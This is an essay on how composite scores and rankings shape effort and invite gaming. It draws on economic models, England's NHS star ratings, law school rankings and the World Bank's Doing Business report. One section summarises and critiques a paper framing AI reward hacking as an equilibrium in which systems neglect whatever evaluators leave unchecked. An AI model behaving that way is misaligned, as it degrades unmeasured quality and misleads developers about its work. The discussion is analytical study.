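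Distortion also does harm by drawing effort into activities that raise the score without producing anything of value. Suppose the department measures teaching with student questionnaires. One unit of effort on preparing classes adds 1 point to the questionnaire score and 1 unit of learning. One unit of effort on courting good reviews adds 2 points and no learning. If $e$ units of effort on each activity cost the lecturer $e^2/2$ and the department pays her $b$ per point, she puts $b$ units into preparation and $2b$ into courting reviews. At $b = 1$, the students gain 1 unit of learning, but her effort costs 2.5, so the scheme does more harm than good. The best rate is $b = 0.2$, which yields a net benefit of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a measure that she could not game.

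Lowering the rate reduces the waste, but preparation and gaming shrink in the same proportion, so two thirds of her effort still goes into courting reviews. To change that share, the department would have to measure something else as well.

### When a weighted score rewards real work

A second measure can help even if people can game it too. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) give the example of a student who can study, cheat on a test, or copy homework answers from the internet. An hour of studying adds 2 points to the test score and 2 to the homework score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. If the teacher grades only the test, cheating raises the grade most, and if the teacher grades only the homework, copying does. But if the grade is the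 average of the two scores, and each hour adds as much as the one before, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5.

Here a composite score discourages gaming that either component alone would have encouraged, because studying raises both. This works only if the weights are fairly balanced, with between a third and two thirds on the test. At a weight of 0.7, an hour of cheating on the test adds 2.1 points, which is more than an hour of studying adds.

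Kleinberg and Raghavan found a general test for whether suitable weights exist. It compares an hour of studying with the time the student would need to earn the same points by cheating and copying. They prove that if cheating and copying would take longer, some pair of weights makes studying her best choice, even if her effort has diminishing returns. Here she would need 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all, so such weights exist. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, she would need only 48 minutes. She could use the other 12 to earn more points, so no weights would get her to study.

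A more sophisticated formula would not get her to study either. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if a rule that never penalises better results can induce the effort the teacher wants, some weighted sum can too. This is a strong argument for weighted sums, which critics tend to blame for problems that come from the measurements.

The theorem assumes that the teacher knows how many points each action earns and that the student finds the best response. Few designers know this much about the people they score. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that hiding the weights is not a robust solution, because people can learn about them from the decisions, and insiders learn more than outsiders. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect it.

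### When maximising the score is what the designers wanted

A defender of composite scores could say that the lecturer who spends all ten hours on teaching has done what her department asked. Under its weights, 1.5 points of teaching make up for 1 point of research. If its members believe this, her 20 points of teaching are worth more to them than the 10 points of research she could have earned instead. She has specialised in what she does most productively, which is not gaming.

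This is true but incomplete. If a score is correct and complete, its designers should want people to maximise it. Maximising a score causes harm only if the score is incorrect or leaves something out. The department could have gone wrong in four places.

A committee may choose the wrong weights. It might set 0.6 and 0.4 with care while thinking of lecturers who do some teaching and some research, and then be dismayed by one who does no research. Weights that describe a sensible trade-off near the usual mix can be badly wrong at the extremes, and a weighted sum tends to push people towards those extremes when returns are constant.

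Even correct weights don't prevent gaming when people can distort the measures. For example, a lecturer can raise her questionnaire score by courting good reviews, without teaching any better.

The score may also be incomplete. If it gives no credit for helping a struggling student after class, every hour she spends on this leaves her score 0.8 points lower than it could have been, whether the student needed a little encouragement or was about to drop out.

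The department may also lack the lecturer's knowledge of local conditions. Suppose that, on average across courses, preparation raises questionnaire scores and learning by the same amount. In statistics, an hour of preparation adds 3 points and 1 unit of learning, but in essay writing it adds 1 point and 3 units of learning. The dean sees only the averages and is satisfied. The lecturer knows how her courses differ, so she puts her hours into statistics, where they raise her scores more. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit Baker with an early model of this problem, in which the employer cannot tell which situation a worker faced.

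None of these failures is certain to cause harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's student studies even though both of her grades are easy to game. A lecturer who cares about learning for its own sake may teach the essay course properly and accept a lower score.

### Managers who care about what the score neglects

Employers could try to hire such people on purpose. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) use this idea to explain why companies that profess social or environmental goals often pay their executives mainly for financial results. They argue that this practice, which one legal scholar had called window dressing, can be the best policy for a company that sincerely holds those goals, provided it hires a manager who cares more about the badly measured goal than the company does.

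In their model, a manager divides a fixed resource between two goals, such as profit and environmental impact. The manager knows more than the board about where the resource will do most good, and the board wants to reward the manager for using that knowledge. A bonus works well for profit, which the company measures accurately, but a large bonus for impact would mostly lead the manager to chase flawed metrics. If the board instead pays more for profit than for impact, the manager will put too much of the resource into profit. A manager with a personal bias towards impact offsets this.

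Let $a^*$ be the share of the resource that the board would like to go to profit, and $\alpha$ the share that the manager would choose without bonuses. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the correlations between measured and real productivity for profit and impact. If all the quantities vary equally, the best manager to hire has

$$\alpha = a^* - \frac{\rho_1 - \rho_2}{3c + k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ now stand for how much the manager and the board dislike departures from their preferred shares.

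Suppose the board wants an even split, $\rho_1$ is 0.9, $\rho_2$ is 0.5, and $c$ and $k$ are both 1. Without bonuses, the best manager would put 40 per cent into profit. The board pays bonus rates of 0.40 for profit and 0.30 for impact, which bring the average share back to exactly 50 per cent. A manager who also preferred an even split would get rates of about 0.38 and 0.32, and would put an average of 57 per cent into profit.

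Hiring the biased manager brings only a small benefit in this example. The model's total surplus is 1 without bonuses, 1.252 with bonuses and a manager who shares the board's preferences, and 1.255 with bonuses and the biased manager. Bonuses produce nearly all of the gain, and hiring the biased manager adds about one per cent to it. That addition would be larger if impact were harder to measure. It disappears if the manager has no useful private knowledge, if both measures are worthless, or if both are perfect.

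Chaigneau and Sahuguet assume that pay is a weighted sum, that the board can tell what a candidate cares about, and that the manager's preferences don't change. Choosing a manager is harder than the second assumption suggests, because a large bonus for profit may attract candidates who care about little else. They see the same danger for hospitals that pay doctors for short-term results, and suggest that better screening might help. The assumption of fixed preferences seems the most doubtful. If several years of bonuses for profit taught a manager to care more about profit, the bias that made the policy work would gradually weaken. Chaigneau and Sahuguet mention research on such effects only in a footnote and leave it aside.

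Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) don't test their theory on data in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*. Weak bonuses for environmental results fit both their explanation and the charge that such bonuses are window dressing, so a test would need evidence about what the managers cared about when companies hired them. They also argue that a manager's bias towards the worse-measured activity can allow stronger incentives for profit without distorting how a company uses its resources.

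### The multitask model and AI evaluation

In March 2026, Wang and Huang applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that the quality of an AI system's work has many dimensions, that evaluators check only some of them, and that the system has limited effort to divide among them. They conclude that the system will always put too little effort into the dimensions that nobody checks, whatever training method its developers use.

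If the designers give dimension $i$ a true weight of $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it with a weight of $r_i$, Wang and Huang describe the system as maximising a weighted sum with weights

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i.$$

For unchecked dimensions, $r_i$ is zero. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' real aims, governs the system's behaviour. For example, two dimensions might each have a true weight of 1, with the evaluators checking only one of them and also giving it a weight of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the system's weights are 1 for the checked dimension and 0.5 for the unchecked one. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the system puts 80 per cent of its effort into the checked dimension, although the designers wanted half.

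Wang and Huang propose dividing each $\tilde{w}_i$ by $w_i$ to get a distortion index that developers could calculate before releasing a system. With a fixed budget, only the relative weights matter, so a checked dimension with an index below 1 can still get more effort than the designers want, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim that it will get less. If the evaluation weight in the example falls to 0.9, the checked dimension has an index of 0.95 but gets 78 per cent of the effort, because the index for the unchecked dimension is only 0.5. The index still correctly identifies the unchecked dimension as the most neglected.

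The main conclusion also depends heavily on assumptions that Wang and Huang call undeniable. Each unit of effort in their model improves only one dimension, which rules out anything like studying in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, rewarding accuracy could improve coherence even if nobody checks for coherence. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers would weaken the effect, but maintain that some neglect would remain. The conclusion depends on the fixed budget too. A system produces each answer with finite computation, but politeness and accuracy don't necessarily compete for it the way research and teaching compete for a lecturer's week.

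Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems use more tools, because evaluators have to check each tool and how the tools work together. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension, 10 tools have 55 dimensions and 100 tools have 5,050. Evaluators who can cover five dimensions per tool would check 91 per cent of them with 10 tools but only 10 per cent with 100. This calculation counts every dimension equally, but many pairs of tools may interact in ways that hardly matter.

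Developers might hope to avoid the problem by giving one overall score to everything the system does. A single score can cover several dimensions, just as the student's grade depends on both her test and her homework. Wang and Huang object to this approach on the grounds that a single number covers only one dimension, but their own model adds several checked dimensions into one total for the system to maximise.

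Wang and Huang report no experiments. They suggest giving the same AI system different numbers of tools and measuring its work on dimensions the evaluation leaves out, to see whether quality there falls as the number of tools grows.

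## What ranked schools, hospitals and governments did

Holmstrom and Milgrom expected workers to move effort towards whatever an employer pays for. In the early 2000s, the government began to rank England's National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and ambulance services, which provided a rough test of this idea. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had much the same health system but chose not to rank their hospitals and ambulance services, so researchers could compare the four.

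From 2001 to 2005 the English government gave NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulance services and other care) a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Each rating combined about 50 measures (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). A few, mostly about waiting, were "key targets", and the rest made up a "balanced scorecard" that counted for less.

### How a trust lost its stars

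*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how ambulance trusts received penalty points for missing the key targets. The main target concerned category A calls, emergencies that might be immediately life-threatening. In 2004–05, a trust that reached at least 75 per cent of these calls within eight minutes received no penalty points. A trust that reached between 65 and 74 per cent received two points, and one that reached less than 65 per cent received six. A trust with a total of four points got one star, and a trust with six or more got none.

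A rise from 64 to 65 per cent therefore saved a trust four points. A rise from 65 to 74 per cent saved it none, although nine more patients in every hundred got a fast ambulance. Once a trust had its six points, good results elsewhere could not make up for slow ambulances, although they could have in a plain weighted sum.

The scorecard was much harder to understand. Until the final year, a trust's marks on it depended on how other trusts did, so managers could not tell in advance how much an improvement would raise their marks. The rules for deciding between two and three stars were so complicated that trusts struggled to work out why their rating had changed.

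A rating of zero stars was easy to understand. Twelve hospitals received it in the first year. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom from central control.

### Faster ambulances and shorter waits

Bevan and Hamblin counted how many ambulance trusts met each of four standards. There were 32 trusts in 2000–01, the last year before the ratings applied to them, and 31 afterwards.

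| Standard | Role in the rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Scorecard until 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
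| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Effort seems to have followed the scoring closely. Trusts improved most on the target that was most dangerous for them to miss. On less urgent calls, they made no lasting progress while those calls counted only in the scorecard, and did worse after the government dropped that target in April 2004. Six months later, the government introduced a key target for some of these calls, those in category B. Sorting calls by urgency was meant to send ambulances to the worst emergencies first, so the flat bottom row is less of a failing than it looks.

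Some of the improvement came from ordinary good management. After the London Ambulance Service adopted a service improvement plan, the share of category A calls it reached within eight minutes rose from 40 to 75.1 per cent. In Essex, new managers hired more staff, bought vehicles and equipment, and developed care outside normal hours.

Wales had the same 75 per cent target, due by the end of 2001, and its ambulance service never met it. The Welsh government responded by lowering the target to 65 per cent in 2004 and 60 per cent in 2005, and the service missed those too. Scotland also reached fewer than 60 per cent of these calls in time, and Northern Ireland reached 51 per cent in 2005–06. Lower spending does not explain the Welsh result, because Wales spent more per head on ambulances than rural services in England did. Different definitions of category A do not explain it either. Welsh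 auditors looked at 471,000 emergency calls and found that English rules would have put only 0.6 per cent more of them in that category.

Hospital waiting times differed just as sharply between England and the rest of the UK. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned treatment, according to official figures that Bevan and Hood collected. In Scotland, 10 per cent of patients on the waiting list had waited that long, compared with 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

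Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, made the most careful comparison. They subtracted the change in Scotland after 2000 from the change in England, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. They also used unpublished data, because Scotland's published statistics left out patients on a "deferred" list. The size of the effect varied with the data, but in every version the English policy shortened waits. It cut the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20 per cent, and the number waiting a year or more by nearly 60 per cent. A seminar summary from the Office of Health Economics in London (OHE, 2016) gives the six-month result as a fall of 6 or 7 percentage points, which brought England roughly level with Scotland.

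England was therefore catching up, which may be easier than pulling ahead. Health spending may also have risen faster in England than in Scotland, which Propper and colleagues tried to allow for. The larger uncertainty is which part of England's policy caused the improvement. England had published targets, a composite score and a real threat to managers' jobs, while Scotland had targets but few consequences for missing them. The comparison shows that the English package worked, but not how much of the improvement came from combining the measures into stars.

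An experiment in Wisconsin isolated the effect of publicity. Judith Hibbard's team ranked 24 hospitals using two summary indices of deaths and complications, one for surgery and one for other care, and publicized the results through a website, libraries and the local newspaper. A second set of hospitals got a report privately, and a third set got none. Bevan and Hamblin recount that hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other sets. These hospitals lost no patients to better-ranked rivals, and their managers had not expected to lose any, so they were motivated by concern for their reputation.

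Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a ranking must be able to embarrass people to have any effect. They had some stake in the question. Bevan led the health inspectorate's contribution to developing the star ratings, according to LSE, his university, and Hamblin analysed ambulance data for the inspectorate. But they also published much of the evidence of cheating, so it would be hard to accuse them of protecting the scheme.

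### Patients who earned no stars

One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Staff filed an incident form for every patient harmed, and the forms showed that 25 people had lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood, who take the case from a 2003 parliamentary inquiry, think the true number was probably higher.

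Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the weeks when inspectors were measuring. Other hospitals kept patients in ambulances queuing outside until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. This improved the hospitals' figures but prevented ambulance crews from answering their next calls. Because hospital and ambulance trusts received separate star ratings, no rating captured the total effect on a patient who relied on both.

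General practices had to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. Many did so by refusing to book anything further ahead. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the *BMJ*, cites a survey in which 30 per cent of patients said they could not book three or more working days in advance.

Such stories don't show how common the harm was. Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked for it across English hospitals in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* and found that waits had fallen "without apparent reductions in other aspects of patient care". OHE reports that the study's indicators included deaths. The stories and the study can both be right, because measures like these would pick up a general decline in treatment, but the death rate wouldn't show that patients at one clinic were slowly going blind.

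The stars were also a poor guide to the quality of care that the targets did not cover. A study of intensive care units found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. Bevan and Hood point out that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously bad service, and a zero-star trust could contain an excellent one.

### Easier patients and convenient definitions

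A hospital can also improve its results by changing whom it treats. Since 1989, New York State has published death rates after heart bypass operations for both hospitals and individual surgeons, adjusted for how ill the patients were. By 1992 it had the lowest adjusted death rate of any state. But only about 2 per cent of patients die after such surgery, so a single extra death sharply raises a surgeon's rate for the year, and critics argued that surgeons had begun to turn away the riskiest patients. These patients often stand to gain the most from an operation. Bevan and Hood call the evidence that surgeons turned them away anecdotal, and the dispute over how much of New York's improvement was real continues.

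Ambulance trusts could not refuse calls, but they could decide how to classify them. Some trusts put fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in category A, for life-threatening emergencies, and others put more than 50 per cent there. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms upgraded a call if an ambulance could reach it in time and downgraded it if not. Inspectors found hard proof of this at only one trust. The differences between trusts persisted from 2001 to 2005, which suggests that some trusts had different ideas of what is life-threatening.

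Trusts could also choose where to station their ambulances. Several reportedly moved them from the countryside into towns, where they could reach most people within eight minutes. This made sense for meeting the 75 per cent target, but it could leave rural patients waiting longer in an emergency, and Bevan and Hamblin doubt that the officials who wrote the target would have approved. The 19-minute target did at least limit how much rural response times could worsen.

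### Altered records

The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, discovered that one ambulance service had been "correcting" response times of just over eight minutes to just under. It went on to check every service in England. Response times normally tail off smoothly, with slightly fewer calls answered in each successive interval. The inspectors took the pattern between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict how many calls should fall between eight and nine. In about a third of trusts there were signs that staff had moved calls across the line. (Another trust had spikes at every whole minute, but its staff were only rounding.)

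The inspectors estimated that corrections improved a trust's figures by at most 6 per cent, compared with gains of up to 20 per cent since 1999. This suggests that most of the improvement in recorded times was real. It is weaker evidence about how long patients waited, because trusts also disagreed about when to start timing.

Hospitals altered records too. The National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The Audit Commission then made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed at between 7 and 33 per cent, depending on the study. But nobody audited the data systematically, and Bevan and Hood suspected that ministers preferred not to know.

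Patient surveys provide a check on the official figures because hospitals could not edit the answers. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients said they had been dealt with in that time. Two years earlier the share of patients saying so was 69 per cent. Patients therefore reported an improvement, but their answers remained well below the official figure.

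The government stopped awarding stars after 2005 but kept many of the targets. In September 2025 it began publicly ranking English trusts again, in quarterly league tables.

### Law schools and universities

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools by a weighted sum. In the 2000s it gave 40 per cent to reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25 per cent to selectivity, 20 per cent to graduates' jobs and bar exam results, and 15 per cent to spending, staffing and libraries.

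The sociologists Espeland and Sauder interviewed 137 law school administrators and academics for *Rating the Rankings* (2009). They found that a change in rank could bring champagne and bonuses, or emergency meetings and fear of dismissal. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they concluded that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their position and that many spent heavily in a kind of arms race. Interviews can show what schools do and why, but they don't measure how many places each tactic gained.

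Until 2009 *U.S. News* counted only the test scores of full-time entrants, so some law schools placed applicants with weaker scores in part-time programmes, where they would not lower the average. Other schools found their graduates jobs that had little to do with law. *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Sauder was unimpressed, saying "It's a continual game" in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about his book with Espeland.

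The magazine still publishes the ranking, but it changed the formula in 2023 after Yale, Harvard and other leading law schools refused to take part. It cut the weight on reputation from 40 to 25 per cent, dropped spending per student, and raised the weight on jobs ten months after graduation from 14 to 33 per cent. The new formula no longer rewards higher spending, but it more than doubles the reward for placing a graduate in any job that it counts.

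Universities have sometimes submitted wrong figures to rankings. In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, found that the numbers behind Columbia's second place in the national ranking did not match other records. Columbia had reported that about 83 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. It later gave the figure as 57 per cent, and dropped to eighteenth.

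The Shanghai ranking of world universities bases 20 per cent of the total score on the number of staff on a published list of the world's most cited researchers. In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering such researchers generous part-time contracts if they added it as a second affiliation. This required no lying, and the researchers might do some useful work there, but the university could climb the ranking without any change in what its permanent staff taught or discovered. The rankers later decided to count only a researcher's main affiliation. This made the tactic harder but did not end it, because researchers can change their main affiliation too.

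### Doing Business

From 2003 the World Bank published a yearly report, *Doing Business*, on how easy it was to run a company in different countries. Later editions ranked countries by their average score on ten equally weighted topics, including starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

Governments took the ranking seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and it had reached 35th by the 2018 edition. Much of this rise may have reflected real reform, but the report measured conditions only in a country's largest business city, or its two largest in the biggest countries. A government could therefore earn full credit by improving conditions only in those cities.

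The worst known tampering took place at the World Bank itself. The bank's *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020) announced corrections to four countries' data in the 2018 and 2020 editions of Doing Business, after reports that someone had altered figures that had already passed the bank's normal review. The bank's board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible, and released the findings with the bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021).

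Investigators found that senior World Bank officials had pressed staff to change data in favour of China and some other governments (Associated Press, *World Bank cancels business report after investigation*, 2021). The bank was then negotiating with its member governments for more capital, and China was worried about how much of the bank it would own.

China was heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition. According to a press account quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff first looked for a change of method that would raise China's rank, such as including data for Hong Kong. When this failed, they modified three indicators: starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. China ranked 78th. The report alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, became directly involved. Georgieva, who had since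 moved to the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role.

The investigation also covered Saudi Arabia, which had climbed 30 places to 62nd in the 2020 edition. Taiwan News reports that the investigators found no evidence that the bank president's office or the board was involved in those changes. WilmerHale relied on the bank's earlier reviews to conclude that there had been irregularities, and did not recheck the data.

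When dozens of countries have similar averages, small changes to a few indicators can move a country seven places. The World Bank cancelled *Doing Business* in September 2021. Its successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and gives separate scores for regulation, public services and efficiency, with no overall ranking of countries.

### How much was due to the weights

Most of the misconduct in the NHS would probably have happened under a single target as well. The eye hospital met one target by sacrificing work that had none. The ambulance staff who changed recorded response times were trying to get past one number, 75 per cent. In New York, fears about the selection of easier patients also arose from one published figure, the death rate.

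Control room staff at the Wiltshire ambulance service changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, after the last year that counted towards the star ratings had ended. The eight-minute target remained, and managers still believed their jobs depended on it. Inspectors had already named the service as one of the worst offenders, and it had changed its leadership at least twice.

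Real improvement does not need a composite either. New York gave each hospital a single death rate, and almost all the hospitals that responded were ones the state had named as unusually bad. The Welsh ambulance service had a clear target and a published record of missing it, but did not improve until well after England's had. Improvement seems to depend on whether anyone suffers for a bad result. A composite may help ensure that someone does, because a newspaper can print "zero stars" more easily than 50 measures.

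Weights have more effect on how effort is divided among the things a score counts. The ambulance trusts put category A calls first because missing that target by enough could lose them every star, while a poor result on less urgent calls lost them an unknown number of scorecard marks. If the government had reversed the penalties, trusts would presumably have reversed their priorities. Until 2023, *U.S. News* gave spending on students a tenth of the total score, which gave law schools a reason to spend heavily.

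Institutions can search for the easiest points only when a score combines several measures. A university that wants to rise in the Shanghai ranking can wait decades for a former student to win a Nobel Prize, or it can sign a contract with someone already on the list of highly cited researchers. World Bank staff who wanted to raise China's ranking could go through ten topics and pick the ones that were most open to argument. If the bank had published only the number of days it takes to register a company, staff could still have falsified that number, but they would have had far fewer figures to choose from.

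The star ratings partly prevented this kind of trading, because no result elsewhere could offset six penalty points. This protected the eight-minute target from neglect, but it also made the last few calls below the threshold extremely important, which gave staff a stronger reason to alter their records.

### Changed conduct and changed minds

Bevan and Hood divide health care providers into four types by motive, and think the ratings mainly increased the number of "reactive gamers", who broadly share the government's goals but game the targets when they have the motive and the opportunity. They learn to do this by seeing colleagues penalized for being honest. On this account, the ratings led managers to game the targets even though they still wanted the same things for patients.

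Ambulance crews seem not to have come to believe in the eight-minute response target. Inspectors heard a common complaint that if a crew took 8.01 minutes to arrive and saved the patient, this "is seen as a failure". Some staff at one trust objected strongly enough to contact the NHS counter-fraud service. This led to a 2006 audit, which found inaccurate response times at six of the 31 trusts.

Law deans also kept their own opinion of the rankings. Espeland and Sauder found that most educators were critical of the rankings' methods and resented their influence, but could not ignore the effect on applications, alumni and employers. A dean who moves money from teaching to something the magazine counts may be making a realistic decision about how to keep the school open. ABA Journal nevertheless reports that the rankings had become a key element in decisions, including minor ones.

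Some evidence suggests that the stars affected what people believed about hospitals. Staff at a one-star hospital said the rating made people feel that they worked for a "third class organisation". Trusts with few stars also had trouble recruiting, because doctors and nurses from elsewhere were reluctant to join them. They had nothing to gain from raising the hospital's score. They seem to have treated it as a measure of the hospital's quality, although it was not one, at least in intensive care.

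Interviews are likely to understate how much rankings displace personal judgment. Deans can describe the pressure of a ranking only while they still see a difference between what it rewards and what their school ought to do. Deans who no longer saw that difference would probably tell an interviewer that the school was simply trying to get better.

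## How a score replaces a person's own judgment

A dean who can no longer tell a good law school from a highly ranked one has undergone value capture. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives three conditions for it:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of some value, usually one that is simplified, standardised or numerical.
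3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate how they decide what to do in that part of life.

Nguyen opens with the example of a relative who had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners on a European holiday with two old friends. But the friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They turned down the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that the friends never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only part of the holiday that came with a clear daily number.

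The third condition excludes, for example, a person who learns to love jazz from a friend and then develops different tastes, because that person has modified what the friend passed on. It also excludes a person who glances at a number and weighs it against other things, without letting it dominate. The definition still covers people who never had settled values and take a ready-made one as a shortcut while working out what they want. It covers groups too. In Nguyen's experience, a group can agree that it cares most about something vague, like fostering curiosity, and still make its daily decisions by whatever clear metric is at hand.

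### Incentives, tools and capture

The lecturer whose teaching score comes from student questionnaires might court good reviews only for her pay. In that case, she is responding to an incentive, and her idea of good teaching hasn't changed. She would stop courting reviews if the department stopped paying for the score.

Or she might use the questionnaires as a tool. She takes a low score to mean that a class went badly, and at the end of term she asks whether students learned most in the classes with high scores. If they didn't, she looks for a better guide. Nguyen does not count this as capture, because she is still checking the measure against what she cares about. He also doesn't count a future immigration lawyer who wants a high-ranked law school for the influence it brings, but who would choose a somewhat lower-ranked school that teaches activism well.

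Value capture begins when she stops making that check. In the wholesale form, she comes to describe good teaching as getting high scores. In the form Nguyen calls application capture, she still says and believes that teaching is about helping students understand, but she judges each course by its score and plans the next one to raise it. Nguyen's example is an academic who claims to care about truth and wisdom but judges each article by its citations and its journal's rank.

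Nguyen suspects that application capture is as common as wholesale capture. It is also harder to detect, because asking people what they value will not reveal it. Many cases seem to start with someone using a measure as a tool. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit to become healthier or happier, and realised years later that they had forgotten that aim.

As long as the department rewards high scores, all these versions of the lecturer may behave the same way. An observer could tell them apart only by removing the reward, or by watching what she does when raising her score would not help her students learn. This makes value capture hard to study in the field, where rewards are nearly always present.

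### How applicants chose a law school

Nguyen's main evidence comes from Espeland and Sauder's book *Engines of Anxiety*. Before *U.S. News* began ranking law schools, applicants often chose by reading about a school's mission, talking to people or visiting. Some schools prepared students for academic research, some for corporate practice, and some for work with poor or under-represented communities, so applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be.

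Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among prospective students after the rankings appeared, and found that the rankings dominated most students' choices. Some students had a practical reason, since employers also look at a school's rank. But most seemed to care about the rank itself. They assumed that the aim was to get into the best school, and that the list determined which school was best. Nguyen regards these students as a clear case of value capture. He is more cautious about the schools, because their administrators may have changed their behavior under pressure without changing their beliefs.

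The evidence about students suggests, but doesn't establish, that they value rank for its own sake. An applicant who writes online that he wants the highest-ranked school he can get into may expect employers, clients and colleagues to judge him by it, and he would apply to the same schools either way. People who discuss admissions online may also be more preoccupied with rank than people who don't. A choice between two schools a few places apart would be a better test, since few employers presumably notice such a gap. If applicants routinely gave up a school that suited them better to gain three places, concern about how others would judge them would be a weak explanation.

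Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their distinctive missions to compete for rank. This left fewer choices even for applicants who kept their own priorities, such as those who still wanted a school devoted to the local community.

### Governments and their development rank

Nguyen recounts an example from *The Seductions of Quantification*, by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The committee behind the Human Development Index published the ranking with a long report on the many dimensions of quality of life, and warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report. Governments around the world became intensely interested in raising their rank, although a higher rank brought them no money or other concrete reward. Nguyen concludes that the index had captured the values of whole governments.

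Merry's case rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that governments were paid to care, but not concern for reputation, which was enough to make the Wisconsin hospitals act. A minister who expects the opposition to mention the country's fall in the ranking has a good reason to prevent the fall, whatever the minister thinks of the index. A minister who privately judged a school reform by its effect on the index would be better evidence of capture. Merry's account fits both kinds of minister, and there were probably some of each.

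### Why a standardised value fits badly

Nguyen does not argue that value capture is always wrong. He compares it to outsourcing, which saves effort but produces something less well fitted to the buyer. To explain why fit matters, he draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to value partly by trial. They take up a goal, live with it for a while, notice whether they feel engaged or bored and miserable, and then adjust it.

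Like most beginning rock climbers, Nguyen tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale, and his climbing days filled with exhaustion and dread. He then changed his aim to finding elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and he came home from trips restored. Other climbers thrive on the difficulty scale, but he could not have learned from the scale itself that he would not be one of them.

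Someone who adopts a metric unchanged cannot make this kind of adjustment. A Fitbit wearer has no control over how the device counts steps, and an applicant cannot edit the *U.S. News* formula. Picking a better metric would only partly solve this, because institutions have good reasons to keep their metrics rigid. The historian Theodore Porter illustrates this with two units of land. In England a hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each soldier a hide would have treated them fairly, but only local people could determine the size of a local hide. Central governments preferred the acre because it measures only area, so an official anywhere could use it. An institution's metric has to mean the same thing to people who share little background, and Nguyen argues that this makes it a poor guide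 to how a particular person should live.

The argument seems right that metrics are rigid. But its claim that people live better when they adjust their values rests on Millgram's theory and examples like the climbing, not on a comparison of people who adjusted with people who didn't. Feelings can also be poor feedback. Someone who is bored in the first few months of learning a language may do better to carry on, and a fixed daily target would then protect them from a bad adjustment.

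One could also argue that shaping one's own values is good in itself, so losing control of them is bad even when the result suits the person well. An early version of Nguyen's paper relied on this argument, but he concluded that it was undermined by the work of philosophers, especially feminists, who point out that even the most autonomous people get many of their values from others. He is undecided about whether someone could repair it.

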